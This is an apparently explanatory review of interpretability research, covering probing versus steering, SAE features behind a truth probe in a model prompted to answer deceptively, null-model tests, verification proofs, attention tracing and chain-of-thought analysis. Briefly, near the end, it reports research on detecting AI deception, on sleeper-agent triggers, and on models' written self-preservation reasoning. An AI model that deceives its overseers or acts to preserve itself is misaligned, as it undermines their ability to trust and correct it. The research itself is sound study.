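Researchers often steer a model at the layer where a probe works best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on emotions such as joy and anger, in three models that accept text, sound and images. It compared each layer's probing accuracy with the effect of steering at that layer alone.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
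|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count a result as a dissociation if the peaks were at least five layers apart or the correlation was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion, and none met the second.

They report that in Qwen, steering was about 26 times as strong in the middle-to-late layers as at the best probing layer, but this compares steering four layers at once with steering one. Steering layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of steering layer 27, though the margin of error for layer 18 just included zero in that test. At layer 27, steering with the emotion's direction did no better than steering with a random one.

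The distance between the peaks also overstates the disagreement. In Qwen, the probe reached 95% of its top accuracy by layer 20, so a researcher who used that layer for both probing and steering would lose little. In MiniCPM, steering at four layers together had no clear effect, which makes its best steering layer hard to interpret.

One possible explanation is that the model has too few layers left to act on a change made in a late layer. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely tokens around layer 23, so by layer 27 the model may have largely settled on its output. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that predicts better steering the further a layer's probing accuracy exceeds one threshold and the number of layers after it exceeds another. With thresholds fitted to each model, the formula predicted the best steering layer exactly for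 Qwen and to within one layer for Phi-4, but was off by nine layers for MiniCPM.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction may combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in a probe that separated true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98. The model had been told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

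One study ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely each feature's direction aligned with a probe. The second was by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about two.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 features, and measured how many answers flipped and how far the probe's own reading moved.

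| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading about three times as far as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more than twice as much of the activation, so the size of the change doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. Removing larger sets of features high in both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers.

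The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its activity times its alignment with the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 but an activity of 0.1 contributes only 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. When the researchers chose features by both alignment and activity, the ones that moved the probe most also flipped the most answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does depend on much of what this probe detects.

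The flips also don't show that the features produce deception. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", four changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one main probe at one layer of one model.

### Probes restricted to influential directions

If ordinary probes include directions with little effect on the output, removing those directions should make the probes steer better. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this with 50 concepts in four models. They first showed that the effect of a small push on the probability of a concept's words is a product of three factors:

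*effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment*

Capacity is how much the push changes the next-token scores in general. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and the concept's words, so a negative value means the push suppresses the concept. Responsiveness depends on the prompt and equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when *q* is 50% but only about 0.1 when *q* is 1% or 99%.

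In the running example, suppose "are" and "is" are the only possible next words and a push raises the logit difference by a small amount *δ*. Capacity then also contains a factor of √(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the probability of "are" rises by *q*(1 − *q*)*δ*. That is 0.25*δ* if the two words are equally likely and about 0.01*δ* if one word already has a probability of 99%. Because the same direction has 25 times the effect when the words are equally likely, a researcher who measures probabilities on easy sentences could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

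Across real texts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was typically concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand.

Shafran and Geva then trained what they call causal probes. After every training step, they projected the probe back onto the 128 directions with the greatest average capacity for that concept. They scored steering by combining how strongly the text expressed the concept with how fluent it was. The median steering score rose by 17% in Llama-3.1-8B, 23% in Mistral-7B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 118% in Gemma-2-9B. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

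A single direction can therefore both detect a concept well and steer it reasonably well, but ordinary training doesn't select for such a direction because it rewards only correct predictions. The researchers had to measure downstream effects to find the better direction, because the labels alone would not have identified it.

### Locating a fact and editing it

A similar dispute began in 2023 over how models store facts. Researchers had used activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and then edited those layers' weights to replace the fact. They took a successful edit as confirmation that those layers stored the fact.

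*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared patching effects with editing success layer by layer. Patching results did not indicate which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. They helped predict success in one variant of the editing task, but knowing which layer was edited predicted it far better. The paper points out that a successful edit in the place patching suggests doesn't show that the place was necessary, that it was the best choice, or that stronger patching effects lead to better edits.

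The two results are compatible. Patching tests which activations carry a fact during a normal run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can produce a different answer. A developer could make Pythia-1b write "is" after every subject by changing the stored vectors for "is" and "are", even though those vectors do not compute whether the subject is singular or plural. Both methods address the question of use, so a researcher asking that question still has to specify which change to the network they mean.

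*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location. Edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the whole model for the new behaviour. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a behaviour is located unless equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail.

### Benchmarks with separate scores

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, scores methods separately on detecting concepts and on steering. Mean differences were among the best methods for detection, but prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. Sadeghi and Becker cite AxBench as evidence that a trained probe and a mean difference can detect a concept equally well but steer differently, which a single overall ranking would hide.

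MIB, a benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), also has two parts, one testing how well methods find circuits and the other how well they find the variables of a proposed causal model, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. For circuits, the best methods scored connections by gradients or learned which ones to keep. For variables, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. The two parts test mostly different methods, so the rankings show which tool suits each task but not whether a method can be good at one task without being good at the other.

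The results of both benchmarks also depend on their scoring rules. AxBench uses a text's highest token score as its detection score. When Sadeghi and Becker applied this rule to directions they had fitted at the last token, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept. A method can therefore rank lower on detection because of how the benchmark scores its direction.

### Dead salmons and null models

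In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to follow the task. It had tested a huge number of places without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 places at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 false positives even if none of them responded to the task.

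*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can all produce plausible findings in networks with random weights. It proposes that researchers compare their results with a null model that lacks the mechanism in question, report how uncertain the results are, and state which alternative explanations they have ruled out.

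The null model can be the same architecture with random weights. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on *B* random copies, then counts the copies that score at least as high:

*p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)*

With 100 copies, none of which match the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, and the random copies used for comparison kept the trained word vectors but had every layer randomised. Probes on the word vectors alone explained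 about 45% of the variance, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained network's last layers did significantly better than that.

These results show how much of a probe's score comes from the input and the architecture rather than from what the layers learned. The relevant quantity is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on an untrained one. The layers that failed may still contain the information.

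The idea of stating alternatives in advance is older. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that interpretability researchers rarely state what result would count against their claims. Their main example was saliency maps, heatmaps over input images. Many maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights, and some resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The maps looked convincing because people also find edges important.

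Null models and error bars can't always distinguish between circuits that reproduce the same output. In the earlier example of two redundant heads, a circuit with either head or both reproduces the output perfectly, however many random networks the researcher tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that further interventions can separate these three circuits in a network of this kind. If the researcher switches on only the first head for a singular subject, the real network chooses "are", but the circuit containing only the second head predicts "is". Switching on only the second head likewise rules out the circuit containing only the first. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will be needed.

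The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. It also answers researchers who would judge a method only by its usefulness, arguing that without a null model, a method can still score well on a benchmark for something a random network would do equally well.

### Separate questions or separate tools?

The dissociations might reflect the tools rather than the questions. Sadeghi and Becker's results for sentiment changed when they matched the texts, Tiwari and colleagues' results depended on how they ranked the features, and Shafran and Geva reduced the gap by training the probe differently. With a perfect choice of text, layer and direction, probing and steering might agree.

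The measures also overlap. Sadeghi and Becker predicted most of the steering curve from how closely each direction aligned with the mean difference and how hard they could push along it before reaching the largest side effect they allowed. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six combinations. A probe's direction therefore tends to steer more strongly the more it resembles the mean difference.

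Sometimes a direction that can be used to decode a property also controls it almost completely. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) studied the direction that best separates text in two languages, in seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the direction from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. But decodability didn't show where to intervene. Steering towards Chinese worked mainly in the later layers, while steering towards English worked across many more layers.

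The objection is correct that no experiment has shown presence and use to be unrelated, but this doesn't mean that measuring one can replace measuring the other. The language direction and the truthfulness probes both separated their classes well, but steering had a strong effect with the language direction and a weak effect with the probes. The researchers learned this only by steering. The causal probes don't avoid the second measurement either, because training them requires measuring downstream effects.

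### Pairs that few experiments compare

The five questions form ten pairs, and nearly all of this evidence concerns one pair, presence and use. The other pairs have mostly isolated examples. In Pythia-70m, some features mark plural nouns without affecting the verb, and another promotes plural verbs but follows the wrong noun, so what a feature responds to doesn't always match what it does. Mechanism and origin can also vary separately. Networks trained on the same sums learned either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, while models trained with different amounts of repetitive text developed similar induction heads.

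These examples come from different networks and tasks, and nobody has measured the two sides on comparable scales with baselines. For origin, the main obstacle is compute, because each comparison may require retraining. For content and mechanism, the main obstacle is the lack of a good score. A description can fit a feature of a random network, and two incompatible formulas for exclusive-or can both match one small network perfectly. Until a score can tell such cases apart, a gap between it and a probe's accuracy could reflect a fault in the score just as well as a real difference between the kinds of question.

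## Which questions current methods cannot answer

Some questions about a neural network stay open even when researchers have every activation and plenty of computing power. They stay open for three reasons:

- *No tool exists.* The question has a definite answer, but nobody has a procedure that could find it for a large network. For example, does Pythia-70m handle agreement in the same way on every prompt of ten tokens? With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ such prompts.
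- *The evidence cannot decide.* Researchers can run the tests, but the results fit more than one answer, as with the many circuits that explain one small network equally well.
- *The question is not yet well defined.* Nobody has specified what observation would settle it. "Does the model want to write grammatical English?" is a question of this kind.

Some questions have a method that could answer them, but it takes too much compute to use in practice. For example, a question about training data might require retraining a large model many times.

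| Question | In the running example | Main reason it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Is there nothing in the model that copies the nearest noun's number? | The evidence cannot decide |
| All inputs | Does agreement always work this way? | No tool exists for large networks |
| Attention | Why does a head attend to "keys"? | The evidence cannot decide, because the tools explain only part of the attention |
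| Long reasoning | Which part of a long written analysis led the model to "are"? | Not yet well defined, because the unit of analysis is unsettled |
| Goals and beliefs | Does the model believe that the subject is plural? | Not yet well defined |

Some researchers expect larger dictionaries of features, faster verification software or automated analysis to close the gaps. Others think that researchers must first define what they are looking for. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By the model's count, 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

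One reply is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that it had a clear signal of progress, because predictions improved, and that explanation methods have no such signal. They mainly criticize explanations meant for users and decision-makers, not research on model internals for its own sake. Sharkey and colleagues, who write about that research, say its methods need conceptual and practical improvements.

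### Claims of absence

Suppose a researcher concludes that Pythia-1b contains no mechanism that copies the number of the nearest noun, because probes, ablations and a search through SAE features all found nothing. The value of this evidence depends on how often these methods would find the mechanism if it existed.

Say the researcher starts out thinking that the mechanism is as likely to exist as not. If the search finds such mechanisms 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm, then after a failed search the probability that the mechanism exists is

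*(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%*

If a search succeeded 99% of the time, the probability would be about 1%. Nobody knows the success rate of most searches. Researchers can estimate it with "model organisms", networks they have trained to contain a known mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues list these networks as a way to check hypotheses. But a search that finds planted mechanisms may still miss one that arose in ordinary training. For example, ablating heads one at a time can miss redundant heads, and SAEs trained on web text can miss refusal.

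Researchers could argue more strongly that a mechanism is absent by listing everything in the activations and showing that the mechanism isn't there. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come closest to providing such a list, but their reconstruction error leaves part of the activations unaccounted for.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that much of this error consists of linear features that the SAE failed to learn, which it calls "dark matter". It tests this by measuring how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error. A good prediction would show that the error has a simple structure and is not just noise, but it would not show what the missing features represent.

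A small reconstruction error can hide an important feature. Suppose the direction for plural subjects accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations. An SAE that misses this direction but reconstructs everything else perfectly explains 99% of the variance, yet the model may need that direction to choose the correct verb form. Another common measure, loss recovered, tests how well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activation. It is 0% if the SAE outputs only zeros and 100% if the reconstruction is perfect. Because loss recovered is an average, a mechanism that matters in one sentence in ten thousand barely affects it.

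Even zero error does not determine what belongs on the list. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a very simple case, in which every activation lies along a single direction *v*. Infinitely many SAEs then reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, let *u* be a direction at right angles to *v*, and let an SAE have the features

*d₁ = 0.17v + 0.98u,  d₂ = 0.17v − 0.98u*

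When both features are equally active, the parts along *u* cancel, so the SAE can write *v* as about 2.9*d₁* + 2.9*d₂*. If *v* is the plural direction, this SAE reconstructs it exactly without a feature that points along it. Ablating *d₁* alone would leave half the plural signal and add a component along *u* almost three times as large as the original activation. The usual sparsity penalty would rule out this solution, because the two activities add up to about 5.8 instead of 1. TopK designs, which limit only the number of active features, would allow it.

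A complete inventory would therefore need several things that no current method provides together:

- an error of zero, or a proof that the error has no effect on the behaviour
- a reason to prefer this set of features to others that fit equally well
- a correct description of every feature, and of how the features combine
- coverage of inputs that might activate a mechanism that is normally dormant, like the trigger of a sleeper agent

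Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that an SAE with few features can match the model closely and yet may never represent an unsafe feature. They expect adding features to help, and suggest that an error that stays large despite training is a sign that the SAE has too few. But the proof about *v* also holds for any larger number of features, so we cannot tell which list of features is right from size alone.

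A researcher can instead make a weaker claim than "there is no mechanism", one that the researcher can check today. An example is "Replacing 'cabinet' with 'cabinets' shifts the verb preference by less than 1% on these 1,000 prompts".

### Claims about all inputs

Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network includes being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". Researchers test nearly every explanation of a language model on a sample of prompts. If an explanation holds on all of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, they can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of prompts drawn the same way. This figure does not apply to other kinds of prompt. For instance, the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b failed on sentences with an added adverb.

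A proof can cover every input in a stated set. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, in which a researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Faithful explanations lead to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees, so the result also measures how good the explanation is.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied this to one-layer transformers without MLPs that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors compound. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each able to shift the output by 1 in either direction. If the directions are random, the terms typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. If the explained part favours the right answer by 30, the network will almost always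 be right, but the proof will fail.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved that circuits in small image classifiers match the full network across a continuous range of inputs. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single image. They then used verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount, for any change to the pixels within a small limit. For comparison, they looked for circuits the usual way, by testing sample images.

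| Images | Sample-tested circuits that matched throughout the range | Time per sample-tested circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 612 seconds |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

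The circuits with a proven guarantee were only slightly larger than the others, but the guarantee covers only small changes to particular images, not every image the network could receive.

Words are harder to treat this way because they can't be changed by tiny amounts. Ladner and Althoff instead replaced words with synonyms, choosing the most disruptive replacements they could find, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In GPT-2's SAEs, an average of about 11 of the 20 features remained after replacing one word, and about 5 remained after rephrasing the whole sentence. SAEs for the larger Gemma 2 2B were more stable. In one example, the leading features changed from "cultivating a pathogen" to "workplace culture" although the sentence meant the same. Part of the instability comes from the model itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

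They then enclosed the activations from such replacements in a continuous region at each layer, and proved a limit on the SAE's error anywhere in that region. The limits were looser in later layers. Training an SAE with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90% at layer 6 of GPT-2, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay active. For the proof to cover the whole model, each layer's possible outputs must fit inside the region checked for the next layer. At layer 6, that region is about five times too small.

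Hadad and colleagues predict that their method's reach will grow as verification software improves, and Ladner and Althoff see checking the SAEs of other models mainly as an engineering task. But faster software would not supply the formal rule that a proof about subject-verb agreement needs. That rule would have to identify the subject of any string of tokens, including ungrammatical ones, and decide whether "family" takes "is" or "are".

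### What full understanding of a tiny network takes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks confusion over the word "explanation" has held the field back. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but do not fully understand it.

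For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The smallest network it describes has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the network's output follows a linear formula. From these formulas, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. An equally precise estimate from running the network would have required tens of thousands of examples.

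ARC also has a test for whether an explanation is complete, which it calls surprise accounting. Every check that could have gone either way adds one bit of surprise, and any remaining surprise at the network's accuracy counts too. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. For the 10-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits:

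*14 (signs and sizes of weights) + 4 (comparisons in four regions) + 22 (near-equality in two regions) = 40*

ARC judges that this plausibly matches the optimisation. Checking regions one by one does not work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

The 432-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one approximately tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one entry left out. This was enough to design a new network by hand that is 99% accurate, but not to explain the trained one, because most of the other neurons have denser connections and the errors in the approximations grow. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

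ARC's definition replaces the question "does it always work this way?" with "how often does it work, and why?", which avoids the worst-case assumptions that defeat proofs. ARC still wants to automate the work of answering that question. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that does so for wide networks with random weights, but an explanation of a trained network has to capture the structure in its weights.

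### Why a head attends where it does

Early attribution graphs took as given where each head attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain this. A head scores an earlier position by comparing a query, computed from the current position, with a key, computed from the earlier one. If an SAE writes both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

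*contribution of a pair = activity at the current position × activity at the earlier position × weight for that pair*

For example, if a "verb comes next" feature has an activity of 2 at "cabinet", a "subject noun" feature has an activity of 3 at "keys", and the weight for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The full sum also includes bias terms and the SAE's errors.

The method changed the explanation of some behaviours. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they clash. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" only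 in the information the heads use to decide where to attend, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Several things remain unexplained. A head divides its attention among all positions, so a score means little by itself. If "keys" scores 3 and "cabinet" scores 1, and the other words score too low to matter, "keys" gets

*e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 88%*

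of the attention. If the score for "cabinet" rises to 3, the share for "keys" falls to 50%, although nothing about "keys" has changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, but they have to look through them by hand to find out which ones mattered. They also left open how word order affects attention. When they tried to trace how the model recognises the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, SAE errors hid the inputs from other words.

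The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of Anthropic research posts, describes another approach, the multitoken transcoder, which learns features that replace the attention layer. Kamath and colleagues found that errors accumulated across layers with this approach, and used SAEs at each layer instead.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no SAE. For agreement, their method would go roughly as follows:

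1. Multiply the query at the last word by the key of the subject noun, entry by entry, to get a table of products, and average this table over many sentences.
2. Do the same with the keys of nouns that are not the subject, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. What remains shows how the head distinguishes subjects from other nouns.
4. Find the few directions that account for most of this difference.

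They tested the method on heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the items in a list that belong to a category, such as fruits. Swapping the category directions of a fruit and an animal moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other, so the heads must also use something else. For heads that match an object to its box ("the jam is in box Z"), they split each score into a part due to the order of the objects, a part due to the object's name and an unexplained remainder.

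Kamath and colleagues plan to apply their method to more examples and improve it. Lee and colleagues also raise a conceptual difficulty. Their method finds only distinctions that a researcher has thought to test, and these may not match the units the head uses. In a small model with known variables, the head split those variables into finer parts or blended them together. Even if a method found the units without guidance, researchers would still have to interpret them, and two different units might make a head attend to the same word.

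### Reasoning spread over many passes

Almost everything so far has concerned one pass through a network, which produces one token. Many current models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model generates 5,000 tokens before answering that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" needs correcting, it has made 5,000 passes, and each one depends on the tokens before it. Attribution graphs for all 5,000 passes would not explain the answer unless someone also worked out how the graphs fit together.

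A model's written reasoning may not describe the process that produced its answer. The model may write "the subject is plural" after it has in effect settled on "are". It may also rely on something it never mentions, since attention heads read the activations at earlier words as well as the words themselves. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns that people are tempted to take the written reasoning for the actual process because they can read it.

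*Thought Anchors* (2025) proposes the sentence as the unit of analysis, because sentences often correspond to steps in the reasoning. To measure a sentence's importance, a researcher can have the model continue many times from just before it and just after it. A simple version of the estimand is

*P(answer | text including the sentence) − P(answer | text with a different sentence in its place)*

If the model answers "are" in 90 of 100 continuations with the sentence and 84 of 100 with a different one, the sentence raises the probability of that answer by about 6 percentage points. A sentence can matter even when this difference is small. Once a model has written "I should check the verb against the subject", it will probably identify the subject next, however it words that sentence. The answer depends on that step, but the plan had already made it very likely. *Thought Anchors* uses resampling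 to distinguish plans like this from the steps that follow from them.

*Thought Branches* (2025) goes further and argues that a single chain of reasoning is never enough, because the model could have written many others for the same prompt, and that the whole distribution of chains needs explaining. The paper also addresses a problem that resembles self-repair. If a researcher deletes "the subject is plural", the model may write the same thing two sentences later, so one deletion has little effect. *Thought Branches* therefore removes the content repeatedly and counts the removals needed before it stays out. Using these methods, the paper found that sentences expressing a model's wish to preserve itself had little effect on its final decision, and that the content of those sentences did not persist when removed.

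Someone reading the reasoning could easily miss that result, because such sentences look important. The result answers a use question about sentences but not a mechanism question, because resampling can show that a sentence matters but not how the network reads it. No method yet connects activations with written sentences, so a researcher cannot follow the grammatical number of "keys" from an activation into a written sentence and back into the activations that produce the verb.

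Several groups have automated part of this work by having language models sort the steps of a chain of reasoning into types, which works on any number of texts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares the importance that language model judges assign to steps with the steps' actual importance. If the judges rely on how the text reads, adding more judges will repeat the same mistake. *Thought Branches* and *Thought Anchors* instead use a different measurement, which requires generating many continuations for every sentence.

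### Goals, beliefs and intentions

Suppose a probe can detect from a model's activations that a sentence's subject is plural, and steering along the probe's direction changes the verb's form. It is still unclear whether the model believes the subject is plural, let alone whether it wants the verb to agree.

Philosophers call belief, desire, intention and supposition propositional attitudes, because each is a way of relating to a proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that finding a proposition inside a model is not enough, because the same proposition could be the content of any of these attitudes. Take an AI agent whose activations represent "the report is finished":

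| Attitude | What the agent should do | What should happen if it learns that the report is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Stop working on the report | The state changes |
| Desire | Work until the report is done | The state stays, and the agent keeps working |
| Supposition | Answer questions as if the report were done | Nothing, until the exercise ends |

A probe could decode the proposition equally well in all three cases, and steering does not distinguish them either. If adding the direction makes the agent stop, the agent may now believe that the report is finished, or the direction may simply make the words that end a task more likely.

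Researchers could get better evidence of a goal by changing the circumstances so that reaching it requires different actions. An agent whose goal is to finish the report should look for another source when a file is missing and ask for more time when the deadline is too close. To identify the goal inside the network, researchers would look for a state that stays the same while these actions vary, and that redirects all of them when changed. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that the role of any part of a mechanism becomes clear only from what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system.

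A attitude such as a belief or goal may be inactive most of the time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude, because it persists even while they are asleep. Finding no goal in the activations from one conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

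*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why attributing goals and beliefs is harder for language models than for animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but nobody has a comparable list for language models. Saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss is like saying that an animal wants to spread its genes, which describes what shaped the animal and not what it thinks about. Actions also help to show what animals and people believe. In a conversation, a model's only actions are its words, so if it contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement reflects a belief. The problem is smaller for agents. If an agent says that a file does not exist and then opens it, the action is evidence against the statement.

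The content of a belief can be vague even in people. Someone who says they left something at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed. A researcher who expects to find one exact proposition in a network may be looking for something more precise than people's own beliefs.

These difficulties matter for detecting deception. To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know are lies, and a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's most advanced models have the states that lying requires.

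Some researchers hope that models will help by describing their own states. Barez and colleagues list "introspective interpretability", in which models interpret themselves, among the field's main orientations. But researchers have no agreed answers about models' goals to check these descriptions against, so a model's report that it "wants to finish the task" doesn't establish whether the state behind it is a desire. Researchers who take the pragmatic view can set the question aside and train a monitor to predict harmful actions. Williams and colleagues instead want philosophers and interpretability researchers to work out together what lying and deception are, and how to recognise the states they require.
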